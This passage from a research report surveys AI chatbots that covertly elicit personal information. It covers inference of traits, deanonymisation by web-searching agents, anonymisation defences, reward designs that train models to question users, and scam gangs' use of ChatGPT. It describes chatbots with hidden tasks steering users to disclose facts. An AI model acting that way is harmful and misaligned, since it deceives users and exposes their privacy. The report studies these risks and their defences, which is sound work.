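The paper describes these scores as similar to GPT-4's on the real profiles and presents this as a sign that the simulated users were realistic. But the scores aren't very similar, since GPT-4 scored 78% for age, 86% for location and 98% for sex on the real profiles. The simulated users imitated the hardest Reddit examples, which probably explains some of the gap. Even similar scores wouldn't show that the simulated users behaved like people.

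Using one model for both roles is a particular problem because when GPT-4 plays someone from a certain city, it is likely to drop the sort of hint that another copy of GPT-4 will recognise. A real person might drop a more obscure hint or none at all. The 224 conversations also used only 20 profiles, about 11 conversations for each. The test did not include a chatbot that chatted without steering, so it can't show how much the steering helped.

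Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, used real people and included that comparison. Their 566 American participants each exchanged 15 messages with a GPT-4 chatbot. They knew they were talking to an AI but not what the study was about. They then filled in a standard questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. GPT-4 read the transcripts and estimated the same traits. The researchers assigned people at random to one of three chatbots:

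| What the chatbot had instructions to do | Average correlation with the questionnaire | Range across traits |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the user's personality without letting it show | 0.443 | 0.245 to 0.640 |
| Get to know the user | 0.218 | 0.066 to 0.373 |
| Be a helpful assistant | 0.117 | −0.004 to 0.209 |

A correlation of 0 means the estimates have no linear relation to the questionnaire scores, and 1 means a perfect positive one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences in people's scores that the estimates account for, which is roughly 20%, 5% and 1% for the three chatbots.

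The same model scored all the transcripts in the same way, so the gap must come from the conversations. This is the most direct evidence that a chatbot learns more about people when it tries to. The second chatbot also asked personal questions, so the increase from 0.218 to 0.443 shows the benefit of asking with a particular target in mind. The assistant asked no personal questions, so its result better indicates what a model can learn without trying.

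Participants rated the assessing chatbot about as natural and pleasant as the one that was getting to know them, and rated both higher than the assistant. How much participants revealed did not differ significantly between those asked to chat and those told to use the chatbot however they liked.

Even the best estimates were only moderately accurate, so they would often be wrong about an individual. Participants filled in the questionnaire straight after the chat, and someone who had just described themselves as disorganised may have been more likely to give the same answer again. People also seldom try to hide their personality, so the result might not apply to a home address or a salary.

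### Wrong guesses

A model that can infer personal attributes can also invent them. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested 12 models that write personalised content from a few known facts about a user. Between 35% and 49% of the personal claims they made were not supported by the evidence. In a small test of longer conversations, most of the models kept adding claims at a steady rate of about 5 to 15 per round. Unsupported claims can still be true, but a malicious chatbot that kept hidden notes in this way would soon fill them with guesses.

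These models had a different task from those in the Reddit studies, where each model had to infer specific facts that researchers already knew. An operator's results would probably fall between the two sets of results, because the operator couldn't tell the chatbot in advance which facts a stranger's messages contain.

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users inferences that a model had drawn from their own past chats, and collected 215 ratings. Participants rated 77.2% of the inferences as accurate. That figure may be too high, because participants chose half of the inferences themselves, and many people would agree with a vague inference, such as that they sometimes feel pressure at work. Some mistakes occurred because the model treated everything in a chat as a fact about the user. In one case, it applied a detail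 to a participant that came from a job description they had pasted in.

Most participants were more curious than upset, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They most disliked inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, and 15 wondered how the system could have made such inferences. They were also much less comfortable with advertisers or other outside companies using the inferences than with the chatbot's provider using them.

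### From attributes to a name

Someone's age and city don't identify them, but a few such facts quickly narrow down who they could be. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reviews older research which found that postcode, date of birth and sex were together enough to single out 87% of Americans. Re-identifying people used to require structured data or a lot of an investigator's time, but models can now search the web and compare what they find with ordinary writing.

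In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 partly redacted interviews in which an AI interviewer asked people how they use AI at work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, looked at the 125 interviews with scientists. A model picked out 24 that mentioned published work and searched the web for matching publications. It linked six of the interviews to specific works. Some were single-author theses, which identified the scientist, while a paper with several authors only narrowed the possibilities. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

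In several of these cases, the scientist revealed some of the details only in response to the interviewer's follow-up questions, and the combination of details made the project recognisable. Nobody had designed the interviewer to identify people. It asked the kind of questions a good interviewer asks, and a chatbot with a hidden task could ask much the same ones.

Li reported the findings to Anthropic, which replied that participants had consented to the release of their transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. Anthropic called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

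Lermen and colleagues tested their system on 33 of the same interviews with scientists. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of those identifications correct. The researchers in both studies could not be certain of their matches because Anthropic has not published the scientists' names, so they compared the transcripts with the published work and decided whether enough details agreed.

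### Precision and recall

To get firmer numbers, Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then had an AI agent search for each person. It named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest.

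Precision is the share of the names given that are right. Recall is the share of all the people sought whom the system correctly names:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{226}{226 + 25} \approx 90\% \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{226}{338} \approx 67\%$$

Neither precision nor recall means much alone. A system that correctly named one person and no one else would have perfect precision but very low recall. One that always guessed might have higher recall, but its operator couldn't tell which names to trust. On the scientists' interviews, Lermen and colleagues' system had a precision of about 82% (nine of 11) and a recall of 27% (nine of 33).

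An attacker can name fewer people but be right more often by acting only on a model's confident answers. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, had recent models rate their confidence in each name. For the six best setups, only 18% to 45% of all names were right, but 89% to 97% of the high-confidence names were. High confidence isn't a reliable guide with every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 97% of the time when it reported very high confidence, but only 44% when it reported high confidence.

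### Who is easy to find

The Hacker News users had all chosen to publish their real identities. People who do that are likely to write more freely about their jobs and home towns than people who want to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that, because of this selection bias, their recall is probably higher than it would be for ordinary anonymous accounts. The bias is hard to avoid because researchers can check an answer only if they know who the person is.

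Wen and Li's results show how much it could matter whether information about a person is online. They wrote 822 artificial interviews about real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit and linked to web pages about themselves. The five best setups identified 47% to 48% of these people. When Wen and Li searched for the people behind all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they verified only 43 matches, or 3.4%. Part of this gap arose because the search of the real interviews relied at least partly on a small model, and because the researchers had no list of names and could count only the matches they could verify. But many of the people interviewed probably also had little about them online.

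Lermen and colleagues argue that their rate of wrong guesses should carry over to ordinary accounts even if recall does not. That may be true, but precision could still fall, because it also depends on how many of the people can be found at all. Their paper gives the relation, here with simpler letters:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi c}{\pi c + \pi w + (1 - \pi)n}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of people who can be found. Of those people, the attacker names a share $c$ correctly and a share $w$ wrongly. The attacker also wrongly names somebody for a share $n$ of the people who can't be found. Suppose $c$ is 60% and both $w$ and $n$ are 5%. If everyone can be found, precision is 92%. With the same rates, precision drops to 55% if only one person in ten can be found.

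An attacker can respond by requiring more confidence before naming anyone. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one user in 10,000 could be found, their method would still identify about 9% of the findable users at 90% precision. This estimate calls for caution because it assumes the attacker would wrongly name only about one in a million of the people who can't be found. The test included just 5,000 such people, far too few to measure an error rate that low.

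Their evidence on the effect of how much people write is stronger. In one test, the researchers split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets, as if each user had two accounts, and tried to match them up. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Conversations probably work the same way, with each seemingly harmless detail that a chatbot draws out making its user easier to identify.

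In Wen and Li's tests, three freely downloadable models identified 15% to 28% of the artificial interviewees without web search, using only what they had learned in training. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that AI agents sometimes linked data to a particular person during tasks that didn't call for it.

The way a person talks can be another clue. Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, gave models podcast transcripts and asked whether two passages came from the same speaker. When the passages came from different episodes, the two best models were wrong about 25% to 29% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is much too inaccurate to pick one person out of thousands, but it could support a suspicion that two accounts belong to the same person. The best models did noticeably worse when the passage to be identified was only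 50 words long.

### Whether people notice what they give away

People can hold back a fact only if they realise they are revealing it. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short texts, each revealing one of the eight attributes that Staab and colleagues studied. Participants recognised the right attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% expected from guessing. They did fairly well on location and relationship status, but recognised occupation only 21% of the time. Frequent chatbot users did no better than people who rarely used chatbots.

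These participants knew that every text might contain a clue, so users who are busy with something else would probably notice even less. But the texts were about invented people, and users might be more alert to clues about their own lives.

The researchers then told participants which attribute the text revealed and asked them to rewrite the text so that a model could no longer infer that attribute. Only 28% of the rewrites succeeded. Many people changed the wording but left the clue in place. One text said that doing an MBA had opened doors "career-wise & personally". One participant hid the writer's level of education by replacing "MBA" with "my degree", while another removed "career-wise" but kept "MBA" and failed. ChatGPT succeeded half the time with the same instructions.

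Making a detail more general or more ambiguous worked better than paraphrasing, with success rates of 67% and 71% compared with 37%. But the researchers calculated these rates from a sample they had deliberately balanced between successes and failures, so the rates are useful only for comparing the approaches.

### Anonymisation as a defence

Ordinary anonymisation software looks for and masks certain kinds of words, such as names, places and dates. Staab and colleagues ran a commercial tool of this kind on the Reddit comments in their study. GPT-4 still inferred the commenters' locations with about 55% accuracy, down from about 86%, even though the tool was supposed to have removed every mention of a place.

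The tool worked best on the facts that were easiest to infer, many of which people had stated more or less directly, reducing accuracy from 85% to 44%. On the hardest ones, accuracy fell only from 69% to 62%, because the clues were not the kind of words that the software looks for. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who walked over to see the "left shark" after their final exams. The phrase refers to a dancer in the 2015 Super Bowl half-time show in Glendale, Arizona, so it reveals the location without containing a place name that a tool could mask.

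The same paper also uses models as a defence. One model tries to infer facts about the writer, another rewrites the passages that gave them away, and the process repeats. After three rounds, accuracy had fallen from 66.3% to 45.3%, so a model could still infer nearly half of the facts. The 50 participants in a study preferred the rewritten texts to those from ordinary anonymisation tools, which can leave a comment full of blanks.

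*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger fall, from around 50% to below 5%. The method combines more precise rewriting with extra text that makes the attacker's model refuse to answer or answer wrongly. Finding suitable extra text requires access to a model's internal probabilities, so the team could use it only with openly available models and had to rely on rewriting alone for closed ones. An attacker who noticed the extra text could presumably delete it.

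Wen and Li tested defences against models that can search the web, using 143 of their artificial interviews that at least one setup had already solved. Averaged over 12 setups, the success rate was 75.1% before any defence:

| Change to the interview | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Mask names, places and similar words | 62.0% |
| Mask them and paraphrase the rest | 45.9% |
| Remove passages that a specially trained model marked as revealing | 35.1% |
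| Replace identifying details with false ones | 34.2% |

The averages understate the risk because an attacker can try several models. After ordinary masking, at least one setup still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. Replacing facts with false details worked best on average, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and named the right person anyway. Changing the facts can also make an interview useless for research.

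These methods suit text that somebody can edit before anyone else reads it. A person talking to a malicious chatbot sends each message straight to the operator. The user could run every message through a rewriting tool first, but a travel assistant can't recommend a flight without knowing roughly where the traveller lives. If the tool removes a clue, the chatbot can ask another question.

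## AI interviewers and models trained to ask questions

Researchers, employers and clinics also want software that keeps asking questions until a person has explained themselves properly, though they normally use it openly. Several of their experiments compare a machine with a human interviewer using the same questions, which neither the London nor the Beijing trial did.

### Believing that nobody is listening

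A 1996 meta-analysis found that people disclosed more to computerised questionnaires than to traditional ones, especially about anything illegal, unethical or stigmatised. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) tested whether the effect holds when the computer behaves like a person. The interviewer was an animated character who spoke, nodded and offered sympathy. Each interview began with small talk, moved on to symptoms such as poor sleep, and ended on cheerful subjects to restore the participant's mood. The FBI describes elicitors using a similar order for a different reason.

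The researchers recruited 239 people through Craigslist. They told some that a computer controlled the character, and others that a colleague was watching from another room and choosing its lines. They separately varied whether a computer or a person actually controlled it, so some people who thought they were alone with a computer had a human listener.

People who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of being judged and scored lower on a questionnaire about presenting oneself favourably. Whether a human or software was really in control had no detectable effect on either measure. A false belief that a conversation is private therefore seems to relax people about as much as real privacy does, which would help someone who runs a malicious chatbot and reads the conversations.

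The effects were modest. The paper reports a difference in fear of 0.75 standard deviations, but its means and standard errors imply about half that. The team also excluded more than 60 people who misidentified who controlled the character, and people who believe what researchers tell them may differ from people who don't.

A bigger limitation is that the questionnaires measured how people felt, not what they revealed. USC Today, a university news site, reports that in the team's related journal paper, people were more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was listening. Comparing their answers with medical records would test honesty more directly. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) also measured comfort, and most respondents said they were at least as comfortable discussing subjects like money and crime with an AI caller as with a human one.

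A human-like character may have drawbacks over time. Gratch and colleagues mention research in which patients who kept meeting a virtual human tried harder to look good as the weeks passed, while patients using a text-based system tried less hard.

### Chat interviews for research

*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human interviewers more directly. In text chats, 41 university students were interviewed about times when they had needed help with their studies. The researchers randomly assigned each student to an AI or to one of two trained but inexpert humans, and told the students which they had. The AI and human interviewers followed the same guide.

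| Average per interview | AI (20 interviews) | Human (21 interviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Characters in total | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Seconds to produce the next question | 3 | 39 |
| How specific the answers were, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

The AI got 65% more text out of students than the human interviewers did in about the same time, because it asked more than twice as many questions. Much of its advantage came from speed, which would matter less in a spoken interview. Students gave the human interviewers longer and slightly more specific answers. These differences could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with the human interviewers leading by 0.7 points on the five-point specificity scale. The study didn't test whether the answers were true.

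Five of the 20 students interviewed by the AI skipped questions, 22 times in all, while none of the 21 interviewed by a human skipped any. Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing a machine may feel less rude, or that its questions became repetitive. Seven of the AI's interviews reached the maximum of 44 questions. People may therefore worry less about a machine's opinion of them and so find it easier to ignore.

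The AI ran on a version of Mistral 7B, the small model that collected the least information in the London trial because it tended to stop asking questions. The Copenhagen team gave it a fixed list of main questions, with separate instructions for deciding whether a question was still needed, rewording it to fit earlier answers, and writing follow-ups. The system malfunctioned on the first day, and the team discarded that day's four interviews, but afterwards it kept asking questions. Ordinary software that keeps track of a plan can evidently make up for some of a small model's weakness.

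Other studies compare AI interviewers with forms. Friedrich Geiecke and Xavier Jaravel built an AI interviewer that asked people about several subjects, including what made their lives meaningful. People wrote 142% more words to it than in an ordinary text box, according to Social Science Space's *Our Open-Source Tool Allows AI-Assisted Qualitative Research at Scale* (2024). Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* describes an experiment in which 2,243 American adults discussed immigration and tariffs. A chatbot that could ask up to three follow-up questions got more information than a standard survey.

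Unsurprisingly, people write more when asked to continue. But these studies collected opinions and experiences, and a longer explanation of someone's views on tariffs may contain no personal facts. People do sometimes reveal identifying details, however. In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) tested whether people should be able to edit their transcripts and found that their 188 participants often told an interview chatbot more than the research needed.

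### Job interviews

The largest trial involved job applicants, who had a strong reason to answer. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that received 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent that introduced itself as an AI, or a choice between the two. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, reports 53,660 applications in the direct comparison between AI and humans. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions.

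Applicants interviewed by the AI received job offers 9.73% of the time, compared with 8.70% for the others. The paper reports this as a 12% increase, which amounts to about one extra offer per 100 applicants. The AI covered more topics on average, and 42% of its interviews counted as comprehensive, compared with 39% of the recruiters'. Its transcripts also contained more of the features that predicted an offer in human-led interviews, such as a fuller exchange between interviewer and applicant.

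Jabarian and Henkel conclude that the AI elicited more information relevant to hiring. That doesn't necessarily mean applicants disclosed more personal information, and neither measure shows whether they told the truth. There is some indirect evidence that they did. Among people who accepted an offer, those the AI had interviewed were 6% more likely to start the job and 6% more likely to still be there a month later. In the revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no fall in new hires' productivity. If the AI had mainly encouraged applicants to exaggerate, the company would probably have hired worse employees, although recruiters could also consider applicants' test scores.

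The revised paper attributes the gain to consistency. The company's human recruiters varied in how they ran interviews, while the AI followed a similar structure each time but still adapted to each applicant. Someone using AI to run many malicious conversations would have the same advantage over a call centre staffed by people.

About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 78% of those given a choice chose the AI. Spies already use fake job interviews as a pretext, and these results suggest that a recruiter that was openly an AI would not put many people off. But these applicants had applied for a real job, and people approached by a stranger on LinkedIn might be warier.

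### What people told Anthropic Interviewer

Anthropic (2025) used its model Claude to conduct 1,250 interviews about AI at work, which it published that December. A system prompt contained the research goals and advice on good interviewing. Claude drafted a plan, human researchers edited it, and Claude then interviewed each person for 10 to 15 minutes. Nearly 98% of participants rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7.

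Some people told the interviewer things they were hiding from colleagues. One fact-checker had kept quiet when a co-worker criticised AI, and explained, "I don't tell anyone my process". The fact-checker might have said the same to a human researcher or on a written form, but Anthropic didn't test either. The interviewer also reassured participants from the general workforce that their answers would not be "personally attributed" to them, according to the script quoted by Li, who linked several of the scientists' transcripts to their publications.

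The results give one reason to doubt that people who answer willingly also answer accurately. In the interviews, 65% of participants said that AI mainly helped them with tasks at work rather than doing the tasks for them. In an earlier analysis of conversations with Claude, only 47% of the conversations fitted that description. The two figures cover different people and count different things, so they don't prove that anyone misreported. Anthropic says one possible explanation is that participants wanted to look good, and notes that knowing the interviewer was an AI may have changed their answers.

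### How much a question is worth

These interviewers all relied mainly on a written plan and on what the model had already learned about asking questions. To train a model to ask better questions, a developer needs a way to score them.

Information theory offers a score called expected information gain, which is the uncertainty before a question minus the average uncertainty after the answer. Let $X$ be the unknown fact, with $p(x)$ the probability of each possibility. Uncertainty, or entropy, is measured in bits:

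$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

The expected gain from a question $q$ averages over its possible answers $a$:

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(X) - \sum_a p(a \mid q)\,H(X \mid a)$$

Suppose a chatbot knows that someone is a nurse, a baker, a bus driver, a police officer, a teacher, an accountant, an architect or a librarian, and considers all eight equally likely. Its uncertainty is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. It asks whether the person ever works nights, and assumes that the first four would say yes and the other four no. Either answer leaves four occupations, or $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, so the question is worth exactly one bit:

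$$3 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 2\right) = 1$$

Asking "Are you a nurse?" is worth less. A yes would settle the matter, but seven times out of eight the answer is no and seven occupations remain:

$$3 - \left(\tfrac{1}{8}\times 0 + \tfrac{7}{8}\times \log_2 7\right) \approx 0.54$$

Asking what the person does for a living would yield all three bits if they always answered honestly. But if only 30% of people answer the question, and refusing reveals nothing, its expected gain is $0.3 \times 3 = 0.9$ bits. The remark about night shifts is then the better question, because almost anyone would answer it. This is a simple mathematical argument for asking indirectly. Lies also reduce the gain. If one person in ten gives a false answer about night shifts, the expected gain from that question falls to about 0.53 bits.

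Calculating information gain requires a list of possibilities and a probability for every answer, which are hard to get in an open conversation. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier systems that combined this kind of calculation with language models. One chose questions in a simplified online shop. Another recommended news articles, but could only ask people to compare pairs of options described by a fixed set of features. Information gain also gives every bit equal weight, so learning which of eight colours someone prefers counts for as much as learning which of eight banks they use.

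### Training a model to ask

Andukuri and colleagues score questions by how much they help the model with a task. If someone asks for a pasta recipe, for example, it helps to know whether they are vegetarian. Their training uses three models. A questioner, which is the model in training, receives the request and can ask about the user. A second model plays the user, following a written description that the questioner can't see. A third model, GPT-4, sees the description and writes an ideal answer. The reward for a conversation $s$ about a task $t$ is the log probability that the original questioner would give to the ideal answer $g$:

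$$\log p(g \mid t, s)$$

If the conversation reveals that the user is vegetarian, an ideal answer without meat becomes more probable and the reward goes up. For each combination of user and task, the team simulated ten conversations with up to three rounds of questions, kept the one with the highest reward, and fine-tuned the questioner on it. They then repeated the process with the improved questioner. The data covered 25,500 such combinations, built from 110 invented people.

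After two rounds of training, the model's final answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks, where 50% would mean no improvement. Training on questions alone made the model worse at answering, so the researchers also trained it on answers. As a check, they gave the questioner replies based on the wrong person's description. The reward still rose with training but stayed much lower, so some of the improvement came from information that would help with almost anyone's request, and the rest from facts about the particular user.

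Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, reward a model more directly for learning about the user. They started from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that trains chatbots to give answers people like. They added a bonus in each round for a better guess about what type of person the user is:

$$r_t = R_t + \gamma\,\phi(b_{t+1}) - \phi(b_t)$$

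Here $R_t$ is the ordinary reward, $b_t$ is the model's belief about the user before the round, and $\phi$ scores that belief. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for slightly less. If $\phi$ is the probability the model gives to the user's true type, and there is no discount, a question that raises this probability from 0.25 to 0.60 earns a bonus of 0.35, and a question that lowers it loses points.

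The researchers tried this with a teacher that had to discover a student's learning style, and with a fitness coach that had to find out things like the user's age, personality and injuries. The models with the bonus learned more about simulated users than models trained in the usual way, and adapted to them better.

Wan and colleagues rely on a theorem that a bonus of this form helps the model find the best behaviour sooner without changing which behaviour is best. In theory, then, the bonus shouldn't teach the coach to pry beyond what good advice requires. But that protection depends on the ordinary reward, which a developer who wanted the personal information itself could leave out.

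### From simulated users to real people

These experiments show that training can make a model better at finding things out about simulated users, at least when the users benefit from answering. They are weak evidence that a model trained this way would get personal facts out of real people who have no reason to share them.

The main problem is that the simulated users work from a short written description and their only role is to answer. Real people skipped questions in Copenhagen, hung up on the AI recruiter in the Philippines and lied to chatbots in London. Training with users who never do these things doesn't reward a model for preventing them. Andukuri and colleagues found that their questioner also did well with simulated users run by models not used in its training. This suggests that it hadn't overfitted to one model, but doesn't show that it would do well with people.

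These models were also trained for benign goals, and the reward favours questions that make sense to the user, such as asking about allergies when someone wants a recipe. A chatbot with a hidden task needs facts that often have nothing to do with the user's request, and such questions made people uncomfortable in the London study. In *RPS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues trained a legal interviewer to draw out facts people hold back. This is closer to what a chatbot with a hidden task would do, but the interviewer also learned from simulated users.

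Models can also try to get private information from other models. Staab and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4 question another, using prompting rather than training either copy for the task. An attacker might similarly question someone's AI assistant, because it may have access to its owner's emails and calendar. The attacker's success would depend on how well the assistant follows its rules about sharing data, so it would be weak evidence of whether the owner would have answered the same questions.

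In the human trials, the malicious chatbots in London and Beijing, the ViKing phone calls and the week of text messages all used existing models with instructions and extra software. None of these studies, with simulated users or real ones, is a human trial of a model trained for covert elicitation, so they don't show how much training would add to a good prompt. The gain may be smaller than the 72% in *STaR-GATE* suggests, because that experiment started from a small 2023 model and newer ones probably ask better questions to begin with.

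There are still reasons to expect some of the skill to carry over. The personality experiment by Peters and colleagues showed that better-aimed questions work on real people. The operator of a popular chatbot would also not need simulated users, because software like the London team's can count disclosures in real conversations, and that count could serve as a reward. A model trained this way might learn the blunt questioning that scored well on this count in London but drew many false answers.

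## Use by scammers and intelligence services

Scam gangs already use language models every day, but mostly to help human staff write and translate. The most detailed evidence comes from interviews by Gressel and colleagues, part of the same project as their week-long trial. Between 2022 and 2025, they spoke to 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 had more senior roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist.

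The gangs work from guarded compounds and divide the labour by stage. Junior staff make first contact and spend weeks or months winning the target's trust. Senior staff then take over and direct the target to a fake investment platform. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on first contact and trust-building. In their summary, Gressel and colleagues give this as the share of scam labour in general, although it comes from that single division. They consider the work easy to automate because it is repetitive, scripted and done in text.

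### What recruits had to find out

A Malaysian survivor of a compound in Myawaddy, Myanmar, told the researchers that workers had to get "key information" from each target in the first few conversations: name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then decided whether to continue with that person. Scammers generally dropped people who had little money, seldom replied or kept expressing doubts, so the early questions kept them from spending weeks on someone who would never pay.

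This meets even DCSA's strict definition of elicitation, because the targets think they are getting to know someone. The list comes from one person's account, and other compounds may want different details. But it overlaps with what people in the London trial revealed most often, so a chatbot could probably collect much of it.

Workers also needed an identity that the target's questions wouldn't expose as false. Another survivor posed as a successful woman in the beauty industry. The gang chose that industry because most men wouldn't ask much about it and because it made her seem like she didn't need their money.

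### Daily use of ChatGPT

In late 2024 the researchers began asking specifically about AI. All 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT in their daily operations. Thirty mentioned instructions to connect through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Gangs also told workers to avoid Chinese models, for fear of government surveillance.

The researchers found the 34 through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, and some may have worked for the same gang. Their unanimous answer therefore doesn't imply that at least about 90% of insiders used ChatGPT daily, as it would if they were a random sample. The interviews are good evidence that ChatGPT was routine in the compounds these people knew, but weaker evidence about scammers elsewhere. Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) gives a separate account from Duncan Okindo,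 a Kenyan who spent four months in KK Park, a large compound on Myanmar's border with Thailand.

Workers used ChatGPT for three main tasks. They pasted in rough drafts to have them rewritten in a different style, such as that of an upper-class professional. They translated messages into languages including Arabic, Spanish and French. They also pasted in the conversation so far and asked for a reply. This last use was the closest to automation because ChatGPT wrote the content of the reply, presumably including any questions, though a person still copied every message in and out.

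Fewer than 35% of the insiders described experiments that went further. Some gangs used models to vary their opening messages, and others gave workers a library of prompts that had worked before. In a few small tests, one worker used a model to answer several targets at once.

No insider described fully automating the trust-building stage. The insiders said the main barrier was cost, because using trafficked workers was still cheaper than paying for a model's output. A relationship lasting weeks is more expensive to automate than a short chat because the model has to process a record of earlier conversations each time it replies.

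Gressel and colleagues expect falling prices to remove this barrier, and they had already seen more automation of first contact and early trust-building. They think people will still handle the final stage, when a mistake could waste weeks of work.

### Software sold to scammers

Some gangs have bought software that manages their contact with targets as well as generating messages. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), a report by C4ADS, an American nonprofit that studies conflict and security, examines products used by scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. One of them, SCRM Champion, let a worker manage accounts on 15 messaging and social media platforms. It could generate automatic replies, and it tracked each target so that one scammer could pass the person on to another.

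A second product, KT Smart Translation, translated chats in more than 100 languages. It also included a role-play chatbot, based on GPT-4, that users could supply with knowledge about an industry. C4ADS thinks this may have allowed scammers without technical training to pose as experts. If so, gangs would no longer need to choose professions that people are unlikely to ask about.

A third, CloudSeven, monitored the workers. It tracked changes in the emotional tone of targets' replies, probably to help managers check whether workers were meeting their quotas. An operator could also use this kind of tracking to see which questions had put a target off.

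C4ADS interviewed scammers, but it learned much of this from the products' code and advertising, which are good evidence of what the software could do but not of how often scammers used each function. The sellers marketed the products to Chinese businesses expanding abroad, and legitimate exporters might also want translation and automatic replies.

AP's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026), part of an investigation that C4ADS helped with, gives the account of Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, a trafficked worker from southern India. He posed as Ella, a 28-year-old Singaporean woman, and had four days to make each target fall in love. He said he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift, using software built on American AI models.

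Records that Koorimannil smuggled out show he targeted some 50,000 people in a month, or more than 1,600 a day. At that rate, most of them probably received little more than an opening message. The figure reflects how many people the gang could reach and is little help in estimating how many revealed anything.

Scammers who bought the two sets of tools took in tens of millions of dollars, according to an analysis of cryptocurrency payments that TRM Labs did for AP. The total doesn't show how much the software contributed, because the buyers might have made much of that money without it.

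### A chatbot at the front desk

The scam whose chatbot most resembled those in the London and Beijing trials targeted young men in Indonesia. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) calls it "Date Bait" and concludes that it very likely came from Cambodia. The scammers advertised a fake dating and escort service on social media. The advertisements led to a chatbot instructed to play a flirtatious receptionist, which asked each man to choose from a menu of types of women and relationships. It then sent him to Telegram with a code that identified him.

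On Telegram, human scammers using ChatGPT shared the work with automated replies, so software handled the first conversation between the dating service's receptionist and the target, as well as some of the trust-building. Most of the insiders had described less automation than this. The receptionist had a good pretext for its questions, since customers expect a dating service to ask what they are looking for. Once the target trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over and pressed him to pay for a series of tasks.

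The scammers also used ChatGPT for paperwork, including daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value. This was the gang's estimate of how much money it could take from the target in the final demand.

In a second operation, "False Witness", scammers posed as lawyers and as the FBI's complaint centre for internet crime. They approached fraud victims and offered to recover their money. The complaint button on their fake FBI website led to a Telegram account. People who report a crime expect questions about their losses, so this pretext could draw out financial details that a stranger would struggle to get. The scammers mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages or make replies sound like a lawyer's. The FBI has issued a public warning about the scam.

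Translation was also the main task in an operation that OpenAI named "Wrong Number". One of OpenAI's investigators had received a text message from the scammers. The scammers typically translated an incoming message into Chinese, then translated their reply into the target's language.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a larger network, probably in or near the Cambodian city of Poipet, that ran investment, romance, gambling and fake police schemes. Its members used ChatGPT to write and translate conversations with targets and to create advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and accommodation. The network was still recruiting people to chat, so it had evidently not replaced them with software.

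Gressel and colleagues also predict that police pressure on compounds will push gangs towards automation. At least some gangs have responded to such pressure by building more compounds. AP reports that at least 25 new ones have appeared deep inside Myanmar since a crackdown along the Thai border in late 2025. Cambodia's government claimed in August 2026 that the country no longer had any scam compounds, according to ABC News' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026). Even if that is true, the gangs could have moved their workers to another country.

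### A fake news outlet and a fake consultancy

Operators who appear to be gathering intelligence have also used ChatGPT to prepare approaches to people who might have useful information. Their methods resemble the use of fake recruiters and paid commissions that MI5 has described.

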